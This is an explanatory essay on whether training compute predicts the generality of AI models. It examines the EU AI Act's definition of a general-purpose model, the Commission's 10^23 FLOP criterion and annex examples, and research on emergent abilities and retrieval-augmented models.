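Predicting text well requires many skills. To continue "The French for 'cheese' is", a model needs some French, and to continue "48 + 76 =", it needs arithmetic. Brown and colleagues found that lower loss brought consistent gains across a broad range of language tasks. The average score across 42 tests rose steadily with model size, although they warned against treating it as a rigorous measure.

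In a more cautious summary of later evidence, Erben and colleagues write that compute "weakly correlates" with performance averaged over many tasks. That is enough to predict overall scores on existing tests, but not to reliably predict performance on any one task. Performance on some tasks depends on what happened to be in the training data or on how the developer refined the model afterwards. Averaged over a hundred tasks, much of this variation cancels out. In the table above, GPT-3 beat Gopher at supplying the last word of a passage despite using less compute, but it was far behind on the 57 exams.

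Heim and Koessler cite research on "inverse scaling", in which larger models did worse on certain tasks, though performance on some of those tasks improved again with still larger models.

Predicting a model's average score is not enough for a law about generality, because two systems can solve the same number of problems and still differ greatly in breadth, as the generalist and the specialist showed. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, but it scored 92% on US foreign policy and 32% on high-school mathematics, not much better than guessing. Its training compute gives a fair idea of the average but doesn't indicate that the model was poor at high-school mathematics.

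### The dispute over emergent abilities

If emergent abilities really appear suddenly, compute is an even worse guide to individual tasks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump, but only at about 10^23 FLOP.

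In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time (0.5^5). At 90% per digit, it will get 59% right. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore produce a score that stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

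They tested this by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit for nearly correct answers, and the improvement became much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under one of two scoring methods. One was exact match, described above, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the correct option first.

Schaeffer and colleagues give a convincing account of why many of the curves jump. But a payroll clerk cannot use a total with only four of its five digits correct. The AI Act's test is whether a model can perform tasks "competently", which is also closer to a pass mark than to partial credit. Heim and Koessler also point out that people often care about exactly the measures that jump. A smoother measure might help forecast when a model will pass, but they note that the right one is hard to find. Whichever side is right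 about the cause, a regulator who knows only a model's compute cannot tell which tasks the model will pass.

### Why the training data must be broad

Lower prediction error leads to broad competence only if the text being predicted covers a broad range of material. GPT-3's training text came from a large crawl of the web, pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. It included legal arguments, recipes and corrections of people's French. Kaplan and colleagues found that as models trained on web pages got better at predicting that kind of text, they also got better at predicting books and Wikipedia, with a roughly constant gap in error between the types of text.

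The scaling laws also hold without this variety. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis using only code from the website GitHub, and again found that developers should increase parameters and data about equally. So a developer could spend an enormous amount of compute on code and get steadily lower error at predicting code. A graph of that error against compute would look much like the graph for a general language model, but it would not show whether the model trained on code could summarise a court judgment.

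AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, is a clearer case. It learned by playing against itself, and before each move it searched through many possible continuations. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, and they would count all of it as training compute. But like its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, and they place it outside the general-purpose category regardless of its total training compute.

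Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit biology tools such as AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind system, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because researchers know little about how such tools scale and the quality of the data matters much more. These tools also need only about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do. A compute figure is therefore evidence of generality only when combined with information about the model's training data, which is why the Stanford definition begins with the data.

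### Heim and Koessler's case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, make a detailed case for compute thresholds. They want regulators to find the general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, for example by automating hacking. They accept that compute is a crude guide to this danger, but think the alternatives are worse for deciding which models to examine.

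One advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, since planning a large run already involves budgeting for chips. The developer can calculate it from the number of parameters and tokens, as above, or from the hardware. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At full speed, a thousand of these chips would need about three weeks to match the compute used to train Chinchilla. Chips run below full speed in practice, so the developer has to allow for that.

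Outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud company that rents out chips can confirm how much computing a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers for both kinds of estimate. On 23 models, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is small beside the tenfold gap between the EU's 10^25 and the former US limit of 10^26. A much larger difference between a developer's two estimates would be a reason to investigate.

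Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. If a company cuts training compute without changing its methods, it gets a worse model. The parameter count is easier to adjust. In a "mixture of experts" design, only part of the network processes each token, so a developer can add many parameters without a matching gain in ability. It can also remove parameters after training, often with little loss of ability.

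Finally, training with more compute costs more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and those for 10^26 about $70 million. A high threshold therefore applies to rich companies but not to start-ups and universities. Part of Heim and Koessler's first-pass ranking of several possible measures appears below. The ratings are their own judgments rather than measurements.

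| | Parameters | Training compute | Capability tests | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to risk | Low to medium | Medium | Medium to high | High for some risks, low for others |
| Ease of measurement | High | High | Medium | High |
| Difficulty of manipulation | Medium | High | Low to medium | High |
| Available before training | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outsiders can check it | High | High | Medium | Medium |
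| Link to cost | Medium to high | High | Medium to high | Medium |

Compute is not the measure most closely linked to risk. The argument for using it assumes that compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability, and capability tracks risk, but each of these relationships is imperfect. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

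So Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter. A company whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The required safeguards should then depend on the results, and the company should be free to drop early precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes the same view, calling compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" that can show which models deserve a closer look.

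Other laws already work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. The number of users doesn't prove that a platform is harmful, but regulators can use it to decide where to look. Heim and Koessler also think most rules on AI should not depend on compute. A model can infringe copyright however little compute went into it, and discrimination in hiring depends largely on how an employer uses the software.

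Much of this case also applies to a test for generality. Whether the regulator is looking for danger or breadth, a developer can work out its compute in advance and outsiders can check it. But when compute is the first filter, models below the threshold get no further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler admit that some of these models could be dangerous, and rely partly on other regulation to deal with them. A compute test for generality would likewise miss any general model trained with little compute.

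The argument from cost does not apply well to the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model, 10^23 FLOP. Heim and Koessler had thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in mind. At the prices they assume, the chips for a run of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000. Many start-ups and university labs could afford that, and Heim and Koessler wanted a threshold to spare those developers.

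## The EU's legal definition and its 10^23 FLOP test

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model without a numerical threshold. The 10^23 FLOP figure comes from guidance that the Commission issued in July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. Because the guidance is not law, a provider that relies on the figure still has to check whether its model meets the Act's definition.

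### Article 3(63), phrase by phrase

Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, an AI model is general-purpose only if it "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of "a variety of downstream systems or applications". The Act does not define the key terms in these three conditions.

"Significant generality" implies a minimum but doesn't specify it. The phrase could refer to breadth alone, or also to the evenness that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried to measure. A model that writes well about almost anything but fails at all arithmetic is broad but uneven, and it's unclear how much the unevenness should count against it. The phrase may even add nothing to "a wide range of distinct tasks", which comes a few words later. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025),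 a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that the guidelines still leave "significant generality" undefined. The post suggests that the vagueness is probably deliberate, to leave room for new technology, but that it leaves companies uncertain.

"Competently" sets a minimum standard, again without a number. An examiner would get different answers depending on whether they compared the model with a professional, an ordinary person or other models. The standard might also rise over time. A machine-written summary that impressed readers in 2020 could look poor today, and if the legal standard follows expectations, an old model could drop out of the category without changing.

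A model may fail at a task when simply asked to do it, succeed after seeing three worked examples, and do very well after a day of further training. Article 3(63) doesn't mention adaptation, so a provider can't tell which of these results to use when deciding whether the model is "capable" of the task. Gutierrez and colleagues, by contrast, expressly counted tasks that a system could be adapted to do.

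The Act sets no minimum number of tasks for a "wide range" and gives no method for counting "distinct" tasks. A chatbot that summarises a lease, a blood test and a football match could be counted as doing one task or three. Uuk and colleagues found this problem with every list of tasks they looked at.

The condition about downstream systems probably excludes very few models, because it concerns where people can use a model, and even a narrow model can have many customers. An image classifier that a supermarket, a wildlife charity and an insurer could all use would meet it.

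The rest of the definition mostly keeps providers from avoiding the law on technicalities. It mentions training on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which the data supply their own answers, as when a model predicts the next word of an existing text. But it introduces this with the words "including where", which make it an example rather than a requirement. A model that reached the same breadth with less data, or by another method, would still qualify, though it would not have under Engler and Renda's description. The definition also applies however the provider supplies the model. Models used only for research, development or prototyping are exempt until they go on the market.

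### Recitals 97 to 99 and the definition of a system

Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties by themselves. Under Recital 97, the definition should be based on a model's "key functional characteristics", in particular its generality and its ability to do many tasks. This approach would define a model by what it can do, regardless of its size.

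Recital 98 says that the number of parameters could be one sign of generality. It treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. The recital doesn't define "a large amount of data", and it doesn't imply that a smaller model, such as one with 900 million parameters, is narrow. Read literally, it also covers some narrow models. A billion-parameter model trained by self-supervision on decades of weather readings to predict the next reading would meet these criteria, but it could only forecast the weather.

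Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can itself serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into other systems. A CV sorter built on a model like GPT-4 does not qualify because it does only one job, even though the model inside it is general-purpose. A voice assistant made of ten narrow models may serve many purposes, but it does not qualify because it contains no general-purpose model. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

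### Why the Commission chose a number

The main source for the numerical test is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission considered general-purpose models and their uses too varied for a precise list of tasks. It also wanted a simple test rather than a long examination of every model, because many companies with no general-purpose model would still have to check whether they had one.

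Under the indicative criterion the Commission adopted, a model should count as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Language can be written or spoken, and text includes computer code.

Compute appealed to the Commission partly because it reflects both model size and training data, so a single threshold covers recital 98's billion parameters and its undefined "large amount of data". The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data.

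The 6ND formula shows how much data that is. For a model with exactly one billion parameters to reach 10^23 FLOP, it needs about 17 trillion training tokens:

10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which seemed like a lot in 2020. If that were the "large amount of data" in the recital, the threshold for a billion-parameter model would be 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 50 times lower. The Commission's figure therefore reflects the fairly recent practice of training small models for a very long time, and how much compute companies were using to do so in about 2025. No one had observed models becoming general at that threshold, and the Commission published no test results to suggest that they do.

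The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but says it is the most suitable approach for now. It has also said it may take benchmarks into account later.

### Why language, images and video

The second part of the criterion has a better argument behind it than the first. Models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission believes that no other form of output brings such a wide range of abilities. This is plausible, because a person can put a legal question, a sum or a request for a poem into words, and a model can answer in words. A model that outputs only chess moves can't answer any of these.

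The Commission concedes that image and video models usually have a narrower range. It includes them because they can produce many kinds of picture, and this flexibility "can readily accommodate a wide range of distinct tasks". But the Commission infers varied tasks from varied outputs rather quickly, since Article 3(63) leaves open whether drawing a company logo and drawing a kitchen are two tasks or one.

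The criterion omits other forms of output. A model that steers a robot arm produces movements, so it could learn to cook, fold laundry and repair bicycles without meeting the criterion. Uuk and colleagues had asked for a test that would work for both robotics and language. Under the guidelines, a regulator who wanted to cover such a model would have to set the criterion aside and rely on the wording of the Act.

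### How the threshold rose tenfold in three months

In April 2025 the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed a much lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP for any model that could generate text or images. The AI Office based this on four unnamed models with 1 billion to 3.8 billion parameters and training compute of 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The final guidelines dropped the two models with the least compute, kept the other two and added six. According to a footnote, academic groups or non-profits had trained the models below 10^23 purely for research, so the Commission considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. (One of the models it kept is also below 10^23.)

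That is a reasonable way to spare universities from paperwork, but it is a strange test of generality, because who paid for a model has no bearing on what it can do. A billion-parameter model trained by a university is as general as a company's model if it can summarise, translate and write code equally well.

Raising the threshold excluded many models, but Epoch AI had still identified at least 201 trained with enough compute to meet it and 126 more that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

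The Commission also changed the legal language. According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, the draft set up a rebuttable presumption that models above the line were general-purpose, which would stand until someone produced evidence against it. The draft also presumed that models below the line were not general-purpose. The final text uses the term "indicative criterion", which is weaker than a presumption for models on both sides of the line.

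### Paragraph 20: when the number gives the wrong answer

Paragraph 20 of the guidelines allows exceptions to the criterion. A model that meets the criterion is not a general-purpose AI model if it "exceptionally" lacks significant generality or cannot competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that does not meet the criterion is still a general-purpose AI model if it exceptionally has both qualities. In its published answers, the European Commission says the test is "not an absolute rule".

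Paragraph 20 makes the guidelines consistent with the Act, since a guideline could not lawfully replace a definition that Parliament and Council had adopted. But it also means that the compute figure alone does not settle whether a model is general-purpose. If a start-up trains a small chatbot with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the criterion suggests that the chatbot is not general-purpose. But if the chatbot can competently write letters, explain tax forms and debug programs, it is a general-purpose AI model, and the start-up has the duties that follow. To find out, the start-up has to interpret "competently" and "wide range", which the figure was meant to make unnecessary.

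This exception is rare, as the word "exceptionally" implies, only if few small models are broadly competent. In that case, most companies can rely on the 10^23 FLOP threshold. If many small models are broadly competent, the exception covers a large part of the market.

### Eight narrow models at 10^24 FLOP

The guidelines discuss eight models, each trained for a narrow purpose with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. Four of them show how the test works.

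| Model | Output | Meets the criterion, in the Commission's view | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcriber | Text | Yes | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Image upscaler | Sharper images | Yes | No, if it can only upscale |
| Chess or video game player | Moves | No | No, if it can only play |
| Music generator | Songs with sung lyrics | Yes | No, if it can only make music |

The transcriber meets both parts of the criterion, because it produces text and was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission still excludes it because it can do only one kind of task. This is the right result, but only if the model is that limited. If the transcriber could also translate what it heard, name the language and label each speaker, that might count as four tasks or as one task done thoroughly.

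The image upscaler makes blurry pictures sharper. The European Commission says the model meets the criterion because it "can generate images", but excludes it because its range of tasks is narrow. However, the final criterion covers text-to-image models, and an upscaler starts from a picture, so on the plain wording it doesn't meet the criterion. The example probably survived from the draft, in which any kind of image output was enough. The upscaler is excluded either way, but the inconsistency could reasonably confuse a provider trying to apply the test to an unusual image model.

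A chess model that only outputs moves is the easiest case, because it fails the second part of the criterion whatever its compute. The Commission adds that playing chess or video games is a narrow set of tasks, which is one of its few hints about how it counts tasks. It would presumably still consider a program like MuZero narrow, even if one trained network could play dozens of different games.

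The music generator is the most awkward of the four. It meets the criterion only because sung lyrics are a form of speech. Excluding it seems fair in the Commission's example, where the user supplies the lyrics and the model sets them to music, but is harder to reconcile with the treatment of image generators. A music model can write a lullaby, an advertising jingle and a film score, just as an image model can draw a logo and a kitchen. The Commission treats varied pictures as evidence of a wide range of tasks but varied music as a narrow set of tasks, and doesn't explain the difference.

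The other four models turn text into speech, fill in damaged parts of images, model the weather or physical systems, and generate sound effects. In the Commission's view, six of the eight models meet the criterion, but none is general-purpose if they are as narrow as described. All eight used the same compute, 10^24 FLOP, as the chatbot that the guidelines give as an example of a model in scope, so compute can't be what separates them from it. The chatbot differs because it learned from a broad range of text.

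These examples are deliberately difficult, and the criterion easily gives the right answer for an ordinary large chatbot. But the examples describe each model as able to do only a narrow set of tasks without explaining how anyone established this, which is the hardest question in each case. None of them describes a general-purpose model below 10^23 FLOP, although paragraph 20 allows for one.

The draft guidelines described a model trained only on computer code with 10^23 FLOP and suggested that its provider could rebut the presumption because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit this example and count code as text. A model that only writes programs now meets the criterion once its training compute passes 10^23 FLOP, and its provider has to argue from general principles that programming is narrow.

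### Two ways to estimate training compute

A provider can estimate its training compute from the hardware or from the design of the model. The hardware-based formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the training time in seconds, *H* is each chip's maximum number of operations per second, and *U* is the share of that maximum the chips achieve in practice. For many large language models, the design-based estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

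Only computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters counts toward the 10^23 FLOP test. Providers may estimate the amount of computation if they believe the estimate is accurate within 30%.

The two methods should give similar results, and in the draft they did. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, the EU AI Office calculated 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP using the 6ND formula and 2.1 × 10^22 using the hardware formula, based on 35,000 hours of use on Nvidia A100 chips running at 56% of their maximum. This was one of the two models the Commission later dropped, and the final guidelines do not apply both methods to any single model.

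### The eight models in the annex

The final annex lists the models that the European Commission used to justify the threshold. It identifies them only by letter.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Training tokens | Method | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 6ND | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B | Image | 1 billion | not given | Hardware | about 10^23 |
| C | Language | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 6ND | 1.3 × 10^23 |
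| D | Language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 6ND | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| E | Language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 6ND | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F | Language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 6ND | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G | Language | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion | 6ND | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| H | Language | 1 billion | not given | Hardware | 6.5 × 10^23 |

Model A has the most parameters in the table and the least compute. It is the only model clearly below the 10^23 FLOP threshold, and would stay there even if the estimate were 30% too low. It has nearly four times the minimum of one billion parameters in recital 98, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens of text, 11 times as much as GPT-3. If that counts as "a large amount of data", Model A is general under the recital, while the compute criterion suggests that it isn't.

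Model C, by contrast, has 600 million parameters, which is below the recital's threshold, but training it on 36 trillion tokens took more compute than the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

Model B is just above the 10^23 FLOP threshold. The Commission estimated its training compute at 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming that the chips ran at 50% of their maximum speed. If they had run at 40%, the estimate would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP and the model would not meet the criterion.

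Model G trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. Each pass used as much compute as a pass through new text, so the total is the same as if it had trained on 10 trillion different tokens. Repetition may well have improved the model, but it did not broaden the training text, which was about a fifth the size of GPT-3's. A regulator cannot tell from training compute whether a developer repeated a small dataset or used new text.

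### One small model on both sides of the line

Model H has a quarter of Model A's parameters but, by the Commission's figures, used nearly nine times as much training compute. It is probably Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The annex describes Model H as a language model with a billion parameters, trained on Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the model card for Llama 3.2 1B lists the same hardware.

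If so, the choice of method decides whether the model meets the criterion. The annex uses the hardware formula, with 370,000 hours of chip use and an assumed 50% of maximum speed, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta gives the exact size as 1.23 billion parameters and the training data as up to 9 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the other official formula gives:

6 × (1.23 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

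That is a tenth of the hardware estimate and below the threshold. It is also slightly less than Model A's total, so using the same formula for both models reverses their order. A tenfold gap is unusual. Erben and colleagues found that the two kinds of estimate differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

The Commission's assumption about speed may explain part of the gap, but it can hardly explain all of it, because the chips would have had to run at about 5% of their maximum speed for the two estimates to match.

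Another possible cause is Meta's training method. According to NVIDIA's *Llama 3.2 3b for Nv IGI SDK*, Meta used logits from two larger models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, while pre-training the small one. Logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next token, and they contain much more information for the smaller model to learn from than the correct answer alone. Running the larger models takes chip time. If Meta's 370,000 hours include that time, it is part of the hardware estimate but not of 6ND, which counts only the small model's own training.

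It isn't obvious which figure the law requires. The 10^23 FLOP test covers computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", and a provider could argue either way about whether that includes the computation used to produce scores from a larger model. Neither formula counts the computation used to train the larger models.

The Commission would probably not spend long on such a dispute, since it can turn to paragraph 20 and consider what the model can do. That would be sensible, but the annex doesn't help with this because it contains no test scores for Model A, Model H or any of the others.

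### The 10^25 presumption is about capability

The threshold for systemic-risk models has a firmer legal basis because it is in the Act itself. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", on a par with the most advanced models, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Breadth is not part of this test, so if two chatbots could do the same range of tasks but one was trained with 10^24 FLOP and the other with 5 × 10^25, only the second would be presumed to carry systemic risk.

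For this test, a provider must add up nearly all the computation that improved the model, including computation spent generating private training data. If a developer has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The total excludes computation spent on evaluations, on failed experiments, and on training a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from.

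A provider whose model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its extra duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept safeguards as an argument, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. It can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

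The European Commission expects the standard for "the most advanced models" to rise as models improve, but the compute threshold does not automatically rise with it. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP may have been one of the best in the world when it came out and ordinary three years later, but a new model trained with that much compute still triggers the presumption. The Commission can adjust the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that does not require reopening the whole Act.

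### When a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model, so the Commission again set a compute threshold, which the company crosses if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

A company that retrains all of a model's parameters would reach this threshold by using roughly a third as many tokens as the original training. For Model A, that would be 1.1 trillion tokens. A law firm that further trained Model A on 100 million tokens of contracts would use less than a ten-thousandth of that amount, so it would have no new duties as a model provider.

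If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for most general-purpose models and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk models. A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and data, unless the original was a systemic-risk model, in which case it takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

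The draft had set fixed limits instead, at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk models. The Commission switched to a share of the original model's training compute because the same extra training takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed limit, two companies could make the same change with the same data, and only the one with the larger model would become a provider.

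The rule is meant to identify modifications that significantly change a model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", but it is another proxy, perhaps a weaker one than the 10^23 test. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. In the study, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, they suggest comparing how the two versions behave, using their scores across a range of abilities or their answers to individual questions. Compute and the amount of new data could serve as substitutes that are easier to measure, once experiments had shown how well they predict changes in behaviour.

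Pacchiardi and colleagues also point out that a modification can make a model less general by narrowing the range of tasks it does well. The one-third rule doesn't consider whether a modification makes a model more or less general. This matters little for now, because the Commission believes that few modifications reach the limit.

When a provider keeps training its own model, the Commission considers everything from the start of the main pre-training run onwards to be one model, including changes made after release. The provider updates its existing documentation instead of starting again.

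### The thresholds in 2026

Both numbers remained unchanged through the first half of 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, which dated from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The amendments that took effect in July did not change it.

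The lower threshold has attracted less attention. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an end-of-July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives 10^23 FLOP as the current figure. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines when enforcement or new technology makes this necessary.

Enforcement has started. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company that has decided for itself that its model is not general-purpose may therefore have to defend that decision to a regulator that can fine it.

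## Retrieval: smaller models that look things up

Training compute is a good test of generality only if training determines what the finished product can do. Retrieval augmentation weakens that premise by giving a model passages from an outside store of text while it runs, so the model can use facts it never learned in training. The store can hold more text than a small model was trained on, and adding the store takes very little computation.

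### How a model looks up an answer

*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical retrieval system. The researchers gathered 639 million documents, including web pages, textbooks and academic papers, and split them into 1.9 billion passages of 256 words. A small neural network called an encoder then turned each passage into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The vectors form a searchable collection called an index, which engineers can build before anyone asks a question.

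When a question comes in, the encoder turns it into a vector too. The system scores each passage by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. Take the question "Theo Walcott plays for ___", about an English footballer who moved from Arsenal to Everton in 2018. With invented vectors of only three numbers, the question might be (2, 1, 0), and three passages might score as follows:

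| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Walcott's move to Everton | (2, 1, 1) | 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 |
| Everton's stadium | (1, 0, 2) | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
| A recipe for onion soup | (0, 1, 3) | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |

The system puts the best few passages in front of the question and gives the whole text to the language model, which finds the club's name in the first passage and fills in the blank. The model's parameters don't change. Web search works in much the same way, with a search engine's results in place of the index.

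Retrieval can fail because the store doesn't contain the answer, the search misses it, or the model misreads a passage that has it. Much of the disagreement about how far retrieval helps small models arises because different failures occurred in different experiments.

### RETRO and its database of nearly two trillion tokens

DeepMind's RETRO was the first large test of the idea. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) gave a model with 7.5 billion parameters a database of 1.75 trillion tokens, almost six times the text that GPT-3 trained on. After each 64-token chunk, RETRO looked up the most similar chunks in the database, along with the 64 tokens that followed each one in its original document. It could then draw on how similar texts continued when predicting its own next chunk.

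In their paper's abstract, Borgeaud and colleagues describe RETRO as comparable to GPT-3 on the Pile, a large collection of varied text, with 25 times fewer parameters. But in the experiment they compared RETRO with Gopher and the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 instead of GPT-3, because both had already beaten GPT-3 on almost every part of the Pile. RETRO beat them on most parts.

These results concern prediction error, and some of the improvement came from copying. Parts of the test text also appeared in the database, and RETRO benefited more from this overlap than an ordinary model did. But copying can't explain all of the improvement, because RETRO also did better on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after DeepMind collected the database.

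Retrieval did not help RETRO on mathematics problems or on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, where the model did no better than one of about the same size without a database. Retrieval only slightly improved its predictions of article summaries, because the articles already contained everything the summaries needed.

Borgeaud and colleagues also trained RETRO further to answer Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. RETRO got 45.5% right, compared with 30.4% for the similar model without retrieval, which is a large gain but on only one kind of task.

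### Atlas against a model 50 times its size

A year later, researchers at Meta tested a wider set of tasks. In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder and a language model together, so that the encoder learned to find passages the language model could use. The largest version of Atlas had 11 billion parameters and a store of nearly 390 million passages from Wikipedia and the web.

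Atlas scored 42.4% on Natural Questions after training on 64 example questions, while Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 39.6%. The comparison somewhat favours Atlas, because Izacard and colleagues used the examples to adjust its parameters, whereas PaLM only saw examples in its prompt. Atlas also beat PaLM on TriviaQA, by 84.7% to 81.4%.

Atlas took about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's total and well below the Commission's threshold of 10^23. It scored 47.9% on the MMLU exams, four points higher than GPT-3 but about 20 points lower than Chinchilla.

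Izacard and colleagues also compared versions of a model with three billion parameters, with and without retrieval. Each had 64 examples to learn from.

| Task | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 6.5 | 45.0 |
| Checking factual claims | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| Conversation about Wikipedia topics | 14.1 | 15.0 |

Retrieval multiplied the score on factual questions by seven but barely changed the score on conversation. The conversation score is a crude measure, though, because it counts the words a reply shares with a reference reply.

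The other tests included identifying which person or thing a phrase refers to and filling in missing facts. Nearly all depended on knowledge of the world, and none required Atlas to write a program, translate a page or draft a letter. For most tests, Izacard and colleagues also trained a separate copy of Atlas on each task. Most of the results therefore come from specialized versions of Atlas, and the AI Act doesn't specify whether abilities gained through this kind of adaptation count toward generality.

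### Larger stores and harder exams

In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built an open store of 1.4 trillion tokens called MassiveDS and attached it to existing models. With MassiveDS, the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 improved from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA and from 26.6% to 34.6% on Natural Questions. On both tests it beat the 13-billion-parameter version without a store.

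The gains on exams were smaller, from 45.8% to 49.3% on MMLU and from 36.6% to 39.4% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On these exams, the smaller model with a store did not score higher than the larger model without one.

The quality of the model's training mattered too. Pythia is a family of older open models trained on comparatively little text. With a store of 100 billion tokens, the one-billion-parameter Pythia matched the 12-billion-parameter Pythia on factual questions. But on MMLU, even the largest Pythia scored close to random guessing with the store attached. Shao and colleagues infer that models learn to find a fact stated in a passage early in training, but need better training to reason about the passage.

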